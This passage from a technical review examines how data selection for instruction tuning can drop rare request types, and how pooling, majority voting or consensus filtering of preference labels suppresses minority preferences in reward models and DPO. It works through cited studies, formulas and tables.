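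| Examples of the type | 50% kept | 10% kept | 5% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 0% | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

If a dataset has 1,000 types of request with ten examples each, a random tenth of it will contain no examples of about 350 types. The other 650 will have an average of 1.5 examples each.

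Selecting examples by score changes these odds. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the developer keeps the top 10%. If a rare type scores one standard deviation below average, each of its examples has only a 1.1% chance of being kept, and a type with ten examples disappears entirely 89% of the time. If the type scores one standard deviation above average, it disappears less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that the ten scores vary independently. Similar requests tend to get similar scores, so a type's examples are more likely to be all kept or all dropped than these figures suggest.

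UltraMix, a preference mixture from Djuhera and colleagues, shows how much selection can matter. Removing 30% of TuluDPO at random would give a dataset the same size as UltraMix, and a type of request with ten pairs would have about a 1 in 170,000 chance of disappearing. But UltraMix has only about a twentieth as many pairs outside the named categories as TuluDPO. If that loss fell evenly, a type with ten pairs in this group had a 60% chance of disappearing. This is a rough estimate, since UltraMix also draws on other datasets.

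### Difficulty scores and coverage

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared random selection with five scores that rank examples by difficulty:

- Perplexity is high when the model finds the reference answer improbable.
- Confidence is the average probability of the answer over several passes of training.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability.
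- Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much the model's sensitivity to the input words changes during training.
- Pointwise V-usable information measures how much the input helps a model predict the answer.

For each difficulty score, the study kept the hardest examples and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was competitive throughout and often gave the best accuracy.

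Their explanation is that hard examples come from a narrow part of the data. To measure this, they grouped the training examples into clusters, using the model's internal representations. $P(j)$ is the share of the full data in cluster $j$, and $Q(j)$ is the share of the subset in that cluster. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac12\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac12\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M(j) = \frac{P(j)+Q(j)}{2}$$

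The divergence is zero when the subset has the same mix of clusters as the full data, and it grows as the two mixes become more different. Random subsets always had the lowest average divergence. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six combinations of model and dataset, so subsets with better coverage tended to produce more accurate models.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because each one pools subsets of different sizes. A 75% subset resembles the full data more closely than a 1% subset does, and it would usually train a better model for other reasons too. Pandia and colleagues leave causation to future work.

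The divergence also barely changes when rare requests are missing. If a cluster with 0.1% of the data disappears and the others keep their proportions, the divergence rises by about 0.00035, out of a maximum of 0.69. If a common cluster grows from 40% to 45% of the data, the divergence rises almost four times as much. A subset can therefore have excellent coverage by this measure and still lack many rare types. Pandia and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for rare clusters.

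They also built a selection method based on coverage alone. It divides the data into as many clusters as there are examples to keep, then picks one example at random from each. If a developer keeps 10% of the data, the average cluster has ten examples, so ten similar examples of a rare type could form their own cluster, and one would certainly be kept. At 1%, the average cluster has 100 examples. If the ten rare examples share a cluster with 90 others, there is a 10% chance that one of them is kept, about the same as under random selection.

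This method did about as well as random selection on the three question datasets. Pandia and colleagues then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's instruction data, which covers many more subjects. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's scores, in percent, on MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (hard reasoning problems) and HumanEval (writing code).

| Training data | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
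| Full data | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| 5%, by coverage | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| 5%, random | 61.2 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| 25%, by coverage | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| 25%, random | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| 25%, hardest by VoG | 61.2 | 48.3 | 32.3 |

With 5% of the data, the coverage method's model slightly beat the full-data model on knowledge and reasoning but scored 14 points lower on HumanEval, the coding test. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little, but all 30 reduced-data models, from six methods at five sizes, scored below the full-data model. Pandia and colleagues would have had no sign of this loss without HumanEval. Coding isn't a rare request, but the result shows that one skill can need far more data than others.

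Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, looked more directly at poor performance. Their method, QDIT, picks examples one at a time, weighing the quality of each against how much it adds to the diversity of the subset $A$:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V}\max_{a \in A}\text{sim}(a,v)$$

This sum adds up the similarity between each instruction $v$ in the full data $V$ and the instruction closest to it in the subset. Adding an isolated rare example to the subset mainly raises that example's own term, while adding one from a crowded region raises thousands of terms. The measure discourages near copies because only the closest instruction counts, but it does not guarantee that the subset includes every rare type.

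Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on small subsets of five datasets and compared each resulting model with one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. A winning score of 1 means that the two models won equally often. On the hardest tenth of the test prompts, selecting Alpaca data by quality alone gave a score of 0.873, against 0.931 for random selection. Over all prompts, the scores were almost equal, at 0.920 and 0.929. On the hardest prompts, quality selection also did slightly worse than random selection with one other dataset, and better with the remaining three. Selecting for both quality and diversity did better than selecting for quality alone in four of the five datasets.

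These prompts were hard, but not necessarily rare. Bukharin and colleagues identified them by the low scores a reward model gave to the responses, so a common request that drew poor responses would count. Their benchmark results also show an uneven loss. When they selected data from UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, by quality alone, the score on the reading test DROP was 17.0, compared with 26.2 for random selection and 26.7 for QDIT. The average over six benchmarks differed by only 0.7 points between quality-only and random selection.

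Han and Huang (2026) report a similar case in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 10% of examples in a dataset where the instruction helped the model least in predicting the answer. This model won more comparisons than it lost against the full-data model, for a winning score of 1.198, but it scored 35.5% on BBH, compared with 40.9% for the full-data model. With their own method, which favors examples that help the model with related instructions, the winning score was 1.215 and the BBH score was 39.3%.

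### Selecting data for chosen tasks

A developer who knows which requests matter can select training data for them. Influence-based methods start from a few validation examples of each target task and estimate how much each training example would help with them. The best-known method, LESS, compares gradients, the directions in which training on an example would move the model's parameters. For training example $x_i$ and validation example $v_j$, the influence is roughly

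$$A_{ij} = \sum_t \eta_t\,\cos\big(\Gamma_t(x_i),\,\Gamma_t(v_j)\big)$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is a compressed version of the parameter update at stage $t$ of a short trial run, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that stage. If the two updates point in similar directions, training on $x_i$ should also improve the answer to $v_j$.

*LESS* (2024) reports that training on the 5% of data its method selected for a target task often gave better results than training on the full data, and beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points. The selected examples tended to involve the same kind of reasoning as the target task, even when the topics differed. The method could therefore help with a rare request, because useful training data may exist under other topics. But to select that data, the developer must know about the request and have examples of it.

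LESS has trouble balancing the many targets of a general assistant. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, tested it with seven target benchmarks and an equal number of validation examples from each. LESS scores each training example by its highest average influence on any one task, then keeps the examples with the highest scores. Influence values were much larger for MMLU than for BBH, so more examples were selected for MMLU than for any other task. This seems to be partly due to answer length, since tasks with short answers tended to have higher influence values and MMLU's answers are the shortest.

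The additional examples for MMLU didn't improve the MMLU score. With a tenth of the data, LESS scored 64.7% on MMLU and random selection scored 64.9%. On BBH, LESS scored three points lower than random selection.

Dai and colleagues' alternative, BIDS, first puts the influence values on a common scale:

$$A^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the influence of all training examples on validation example $j$. Suppose influence on a knowledge question has a mean of 0.0010 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, and influence on a coding question has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.00005. A training example with a value of 0.0010 for the knowledge question is average, while one with a value of 0.0002 for the coding question is two standard deviations above average. Normalization therefore ranks the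 second example above the first, even though its raw value is lower.

BIDS then builds the subset $T$ one example at a time, always adding the one with the largest gain over the current average for any validation example:

$$\Delta_i = \max_j\Big(A^{\text{norm}}_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T}A^{\text{norm}}_{kj}\Big)$$

Once the subset has plenty of coding data, another coding example adds little, so an example for a neglected task ranks higher. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. HumanEval and MBPP test coding, GSM-Plus and MATH test math, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A pass is one run through the training data.

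| Benchmark | Random 10% | LESS 10% | BIDS 10% | BIDS 15%, four passes | Full data, one pass | Full data, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| MBPP | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| BBH | 65.0 | 62.0 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| GSM-Plus | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 51.5 |
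| MATH | 24.0 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 32.3 |
| IFEval | 17.8 | 19.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Average | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 46.7 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that 15% of the data can outperform all of it. After four passes over that 15%, the model had a higher average score than the model trained for one pass over the full data, but it scored lower on five of the seven benchmarks. Its higher average came mainly from a gain of 5.9 points on IFEval. Without IFEval, the full-data model would lead by 0.8 points on average. Four passes over the full data gave a MATH score 5.4 points higher than the subset did.

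BIDS may still be useful for rare requests. It takes its maximum over individual validation examples, so even one example of a rare request can bring in training data for it. A request with no validation example has no column in the matrix, so the subset keeps data for it only by chance.

Another problem with ranking examples independently is that a small subset can fill up with near copies. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, subtract a penalty for every pair of selected examples with similar gradients:

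$$f(S) = \sum_{x \in S}\text{Rel}(x) - \lambda\sum_{x \neq x' \in S} w(x,x')$$

$\text{Rel}(x)$ is the total influence of $x$ on the target examples, $w$ is the similarity of two gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method also looks for parts of the target task that the selected examples don't cover, and uses a language model to write new examples for them. With 1,350 examples out of 270,000, Mistral-7B matched or beat its results with the full data on three benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, but writing new examples is the only part of the method that could help with a request missing from the original data. This step would still need a target example of that request and a model that can write a good answer.

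### Concepts with little support from pretraining

The same ten examples may be plenty for one request and too few for another, depending on what the model learned in pretraining. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, treat fine-tuning as a competition between concepts, where a concept is a way of responding to a kind of instruction. Pretraining gives each concept $\theta$ some support $\pi(\theta)$. The prior barrier for the right concept, $\theta^*$, depends on its strongest competitor:

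$$B = \sup_{\theta \in A}\,\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

$A$ is the set of concepts that differ clearly from the right one. If a concept in $A$ has 20 times as much support as the right one, the barrier is $\log 20$, or about 3. A barrier of zero or less means that the right concept has at least as much support as any competitor. Wang and colleagues call concepts with positive barriers tail concepts, so their tail consists of concepts that pretraining supports weakly, whether or not users often ask for them.

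The fine-tuning examples have to outweigh the barrier. Let $\epsilon$ be the average evidence that one example gives against the competitor that is hardest to rule out. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a tail concept, the wrong concepts will with high probability keep at most a share $\delta$ of the total support if the number of examples $n$ is at least

$$\frac{8}{\epsilon}\Big(B + \log\frac{1}{m\delta}\Big)$$

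where $m$ depends on the support for concepts very close to the right one. For concepts without a barrier, the $B$ term drops out. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, a barrier of 3 adds $8 \times 3 / 0.5 = 48$ examples.

This number of examples is sufficient, but fewer might be enough. The theorem also sets a second minimum that does not depend on the barrier, and if that minimum is larger, the barrier does not affect the guarantee. The result makes it plausible that tail concepts need more data but does not prove it.

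The selection method, PASS, starts from a set of reference examples and groups them into concepts. The pretrained model answers each reference instruction, and PASS estimates the barrier $B_\theta$ by checking whether these answers resemble wrong responses more than right ones. It also estimates the support $\gamma_\theta$, a number from 0 to 1 for how close the answers come to the right ones. Each concept then gets a weight proportional to $e^{B_\theta}/\gamma_\theta$. A concept with a barrier of 1 and support of 0.5 gets 5.4 times the weight of one with a barrier of 0 and support of 1. PASS adds examples one at a time. Each additional example for a concept counts for less, and PASS penalizes examples that are redundant or favor a wrong response.

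Wang and colleagues used PASS to choose 5,000 or 10,000 examples from about 300,000, then averaged the scores on five benchmarks. On Mistral-7B, PASS beat the best of seven other methods by 0.9 points at both sizes. On Qwen2.5-7B, it led by 0.2 points with 5,000 examples and tied with random selection at 10,000.

These gains are small. Weighting concepts by their barriers added 0.3 to 0.6 points over an equal split among the five benchmarks, and doubling the penalty for redundancy added 0.75 points in one test. The sampling error of a single average is about 0.9 points if success rates are near 50%, and one of the benchmarks has only 200 test problems. Wang and colleagues report only overall averages, so their experiments do not show whether tail concepts improved. They also do not compare the subsets with the full data.

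### What pretraining can supply

If a model already has most of its abilities before fine-tuning, losing a rare type of example may do little harm. Zhou and colleagues proposed this to explain why LIMA succeeded with only 1,000 examples. They checked 20 test prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. The model failed on 20% of them and gave excellent answers to 45%. In a general sample of 50 prompts, it failed on 12% and gave excellent answers to 50%. The samples are too small to show whether the difference is real, but the model did handle many requests unlike its training examples.

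Another experiment supports their view but also shows how much a few examples can matter. LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and retrained the model, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing, so pretraining must have supplied most of the ability. But filtering out those 30 examples, 3% of the data, would have brought most of the failures back, and a benchmark of single questions would not have detected them. Zhou and colleagues also found that six examples could "make or break" the ability to write text with a complex structure.

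LIMA also had a more varied dataset than its size suggests. Zhou and colleagues left out five niche Stack Exchange communities but sampled the rest in a way that favored small ones. Under the usual formula for the setting they chose, a community 1,000 times as large as another supplies only ten times as many examples. When they increased the Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold in tests with a smaller model, its answers did not improve. LIMA's success is therefore better evidence for small, diverse datasets than for small datasets in general.

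Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the view into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it with the help of a pretrained model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

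$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all in compressed form. If a short program is enough to reach $\delta$, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reached 72.2% on the math problems of GSM8K. Before adaptation, none of the three models tested scored above 30%.

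This is strong evidence for common tasks. But the score is an average over the task's inputs, so a short program can reach 90% while failing on all of the rarest 10%. The tasks were grade-school math, English-to-French translation and following precise instructions, which pretraining data cover well. The last few points can also be hard to gain. OLMo 3 reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not raise the score substantially even with their longest programs.

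Reasoning skills fit the view less well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports that errors of style and format declined with only 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as the data grew. After training on 100 math examples, a model could give wrong answers that looked right at a glance. If a rare request needs difficult reasoning, a few surviving examples may teach the model what a good answer looks like but not how to do the reasoning it requires.

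Missing facts are a different problem. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning made it hallucinate more. Restoring a few deleted examples about an obscure subject may therefore not help, and could teach the model to answer confidently when it doesn't know the subject.

Results can be uneven in a specialized field such as medicine. Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a medical dataset and, separately, on a 30% subset they selected from it, then tested both versions on three sets of exam questions. The subset version scored 46.0% on MedQA, compared with 44.2% for the full data, and 39.6% on MedMCQA, compared with 40.5%. On the medical part of MMLU, the subset version scored 65.3% and the full-data version 71.3%. Han and Huang suggest that full coverage may still matter for some specialized knowledge.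 They don't give scores for the model before fine-tuning, so training on the subset could have lowered the MMLU score either by teaching the model less or by damaging knowledge it already had.

Pretraining probably covers the border-officer role play. Web text contains plenty of interviews and fiction, and a model that has learned to follow instructions can draw on them without any role-playing examples in its fine-tuning data. Developers can check whether pretraining covers a type of request by putting a few examples of it into the pretrained model's prompt. If the model then responds well, it already has the ability, although the LIMA conversations suggest that it may still need a few fine-tuning examples to use it reliably. If it responds badly, pretraining does little to make up for missing fine-tuning examples, so deleting them is much riskier.

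## Minority preferences when labels are pooled or filtered for agreement

A model has to get information about which of two good answers a particular group prefers from the prompt or the labels, because pretraining can supply a missing ability but not this information. Even correct labels from a minority may have almost no effect, because developers usually train on everyone's labels together. Most of the evidence on this is direct, since it comes from language models and reward models trained on preference data, though some experiments used another language model in place of human raters.

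### What one reward model learns from two groups

Suppose that 90% of raters prefer an ordinary comparison of mortgage rates and 10% prefer an answer about interest-free home loans. The prompt asks only how to finance a house, so the reward model can't tell the groups apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit gives the ordinary answer a 90% chance of winning, which requires a reward gap of

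$$r(\text{ordinary}) - r(\text{interest-free}) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The ordinary answer therefore gets the higher score for every user, including those who can't use it.

Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. The ideal solution weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if two answers were equally likely under the reference model, the odds become $9^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favor of the ordinary one. With $\beta = 1$, the model still gives the interest-free answer 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 81 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, they are about 3.5 billion to 1. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but pushes in the same direction.

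Collecting more labels doesn't help the minority, because it only makes the reward model's estimate of the majority's 90% share more precise. The standard error falls from 3 percentage points with 100 labels to 0.3 with 10,000.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of a reward model fitted to everyone's labels, and $\phi_u^*$ those of one fitted to group $u$ alone. Then

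$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the labels, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. The distinctiveness $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences are from those of the others. With two groups, it is the distance between their preference probabilities, which is 1 in the loan example. The factor $1-\eta(u)$ is 0.9 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, so the guaranteed mismatch is nine times as large for the minority. The formula does not include the number of labels because the proof assumes unlimited data.

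The impossibility theorem carries this over to the language model. It concerns the alignment gap, which compares a model trained for group $u$ alone with the shared model. The gap is the difference in their rewards by the group's own standard, after the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\text{Align-Gap}(u) \ge C\,\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)$$

The positive number $C$ depends on the features and the training objective, and is larger when $\beta$ is small. The published proof outline squares the reward mismatch, which suggests that $\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))$ should be squared too. With or without the square, the bound stays above zero no matter how many labels a developer collects.

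This impossibility result applies only when the prompt doesn't reveal the group. If the homeowner mentions avoiding interest, a single reward model could in principle score the answers correctly. Zhou and Li's benchmark shows that current reward models do this only partly.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on mixtures of two groups with conflicting preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often each model agreed with each group, in percent. The last column is the average weighted by group size.

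| Group ratio | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

When majority users outnumber minority users 10 to 1, accuracy for the minority is worse than guessing, yet the average weighted by group size is slightly higher than with equal groups. A test set with the same mix of raters would therefore have hidden the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues report a total of 56.8% for this case because they count both groups equally. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of pooling, because the ratio counts users, and a smaller share of users probably also meant fewer minority labels.

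### Why minority margins get worse under DPO

DPO pools labels in the same way. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on synthetic dialogues based on opinion surveys from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The winning responses matched the distribution of opinion in each country. During training, the reward margin on test pairs, $\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]$, rose when the winner expressed the most common opinion, but was negative and kept falling when the winner expressed the least common one.

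Yao and colleagues explain that the loss terms of opposing pairs can cancel out. They cancel fully only if the two sides are equally large. With a 90/10 split, the average loss is

$$-0.9\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.1\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin in favor of the ordinary answer. At the start $\Delta$ is zero and every pair pulls equally hard, but nine times as many pull toward the ordinary answer. As $\Delta$ grows, the majority's pairs pull less and the minority's pull more, which is the partial correction that Rafailov and colleagues described. The two sides balance at $\Delta = \ln 9$, where each minority pair pulls nine times as hard as each majority pair. By then the margin on a minority pair has gone from 0 to −2.2. A worsening minority margin is therefore what successful training on this loss looks like, and the correction only limits how far it falls.

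The datasets prepared for one model were 11 to 12 times as large as those for the other, and minority margins worsened in both models. This fits the prediction that more data doesn't help, although the models themselves also differed.

Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes the model output a belief before its answer, such as a degree of agreement with a claim. One part of the loss trains the model to produce each belief as often as it occurs in the group. The other part applies DPO to responses conditioned on a given belief, so opposing pairs no longer compete. In the loan example, a perfectly trained model would give the interest-free answer 10% of the time. This matches the population, but a homeowner who needs that answer and doesn't say so would still get the ordinary one 90% of the time.

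### Training for the worst-off group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

$D_g$ contains the preference pairs of group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. It then scales each training step by the weight of the group that supplied the pair, with a correction so that small groups don't count less.

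Ramesh and colleagues warn that this can hurt average performance, and they offer a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) + \chi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ define the average, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the ordinary average to 1 for the pure worst case. The loan example shows the tradeoff in choosing $\chi$ when $\mu_g$ is each group's share and the prompt doesn't reveal the group.

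| Objective | Margin for ordinary answer | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($\chi = 0$) | 2.2 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Compromise ($\chi = 0.25$) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| Worst group ($\chi = 1$) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The worst-group objective doubles the average loss, and the resulting model favors neither answer, so it doesn't serve the minority well either.

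Ramesh and colleagues avoid this stalemate by naming the group in the prompt. The model can then learn a separate answer for each group, and in principle both losses can approach zero. The method therefore requires knowing each user's group both during and after training.

A variant with a squared loss, tested on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-off country compared with ordinary training. The evaluation focuses on the worst-off group and does not quantify any loss in average performance.

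The two worst-off groups were already behind before preference training. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these groups were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so in that case a shortage of labels was not the main problem. In simulations where groups differed only in size, giving small groups more weight worked almost as well as the worst-group method. When groups were the same size but had different preferences, weighting by size could not help.

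The Gemma experiment also pooled opinions within each country. The winning response was always the country's most popular answer, so the method protected Egyptians as a group but discarded the views of Egyptians who disagreed with the majority.

MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models and repeats. Each step of reinforcement learning then tries to raise the reward of the group whose reward is lowest. In all three tests, both groups had a higher win rate with this method than with a single reward model trained on equally large groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points, so these results don't establish a gain, but they also show no sign that either group did worse.

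Sometimes one answer can satisfy everyone. In a smaller experiment with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The loan question is harder, although an answer covering both kinds of financing might serve most people.

### Single labels, majority votes and consensus

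Developers can save data by buying one label per item instead of several. They can also buy several and either reduce them to one by majority vote or keep only the items on which all raters agree (consensus filtering). These choices affect the minority very differently. Suppose three randomly chosen raters label each of 1,000 similar loan questions, and opinion is again split 90/10.

| Labels used for training | Number | Share favoring interest-free answer | Reward gap |
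|---|---|---|---|
| All three per question | 3,000 | 10% | 2.2 |
| One per question, at random | 1,000 | 10% | 2.2 |
| Majority vote | 1,000 | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| Unanimous questions only | 730 | 0.14% | 6.6 |

Collecting a single random label per question preserves the minority's share on average and saves two thirds of the label budget. Majority voting and consensus filtering still require all 3,000 labels and shrink only the training set, and both exaggerate the majority's preference. Consensus filtering triples the reward gap, because the minority's answer is kept only when all three raters belong to the minority. But with only one label per question, nobody can see which questions are disputed.

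In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared these options using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. The 1,761 responses received about three ratings each, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of them. The team used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The paper does not report the set sizes, so those given below are estimates from these counts.

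| Treatment of ratings | Estimated ratings in the set | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | 260 | −0.039 |

Full consensus did worst, but it also left only about a twentieth as many ratings as keeping them all. The experiment didn't include a model trained on 260 randomly chosen responses, which would show how much of the shortfall comes from having fewer ratings. Majority voting and averaging are a fairer comparison, since both leave one rating per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting, a difference that can't be due to the number of ratings. Keeping all the ratings tripled the number used in averaging but reduced toxicity by only 0.013 more.

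Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results support the first claim better than the second. With three raters and five possible ratings, all three often differ, and majority voting then picks one of their ratings at random. It did about as well as picking a rater at random. Averaging would do better than majority voting even if all raters shared the same view and differed only by mistake, because it cancels out individual errors.

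Toxicity also doesn't measure minority satisfaction, and nobody from any group rated the trained models' responses. In another experiment in the same study, with equal numbers of ratings, GPT-4o-mini again did the scoring and rated models trained on white raters' feedback 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' feedback. A developer who selected data to raise that score would drop the Black raters' labels without knowing from the score whether Black users would be less satisfied with the resulting model.

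Choosing one winner per prompt can discard responses that most raters accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, which three participants judged. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of those participants, so keeping only the top response would discard at least one with majority support. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence has two reasonable answers, 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

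The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been independent and random, with the same 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to accept a response, the share of prompts with two or more accepted responses fell to 21.5%, compared with 18% expected by chance. They also assigned participants to prompts at random rather than by background, and did not train a model.

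The study does identify a real problem with preference pairs. If a rater finds both responses acceptable but has to pick one, the other goes into the dataset as the loser, and DPO trains the model to favor it less. This only harms people who find the losing response acceptable but not the winning one, and a preference pair contains no record of them.

### Is disagreement signal or noise?

The case for preserving disagreement assumes that people who disagree hold real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels reflect no stable preference. One rater in the public dataset PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, another rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

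When the same person rated two equivalent PluriHarms prompts, the scores differed by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale in 29% of pairs, and by more than 30 points in 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 57% of these cases involved content that gave no basis for a preference, such as a greeting. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. They attributed only one case to a genuine but unsettled preference.

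The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If those raters were mostly guessing, keeping every label would make a model more permissive without representing anyone's values.

However, a changed verdict is not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. The scale itself may explain part of the link between strictness and reliability, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will count as both strict and reliable.

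The proposed consistency check removes raters who contradict themselves, whereas consensus filtering removes items on which raters disagree with each other. A homeowner in the minority who always prefers the interest-free answer would pass the consistency check, but consensus filtering would remove almost all of their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so the check is unlikely to exclude a whole demographic group.

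Asking raters the same question again can therefore help tell rare examples from mislabeled ones, which is also a problem in data pruning. Suppose 10 of 100 raters choose the interest-free answer. They may be a stable minority, or all 100 may share one view and make mistakes 10% of the time. The pooled labels are identical in both cases. If a developer asks the ten dissenters again, about ten will repeat their choice in the first case and about one in the second. This requires only ten more labels, but the developer has to record who gave each label and wait long enough before asking again that people don't just remember their answers.

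Consistency checks can miss cases where raters are judging different things. Some raters may understand "helpful" as informative and others as emotionally supportive, and both groups can be perfectly consistent. Better instructions could remove that kind of disagreement, but they wouldn't change a difference in preferences, such as the homeowner not wanting a mortgage with interest.

### What more labels can fix

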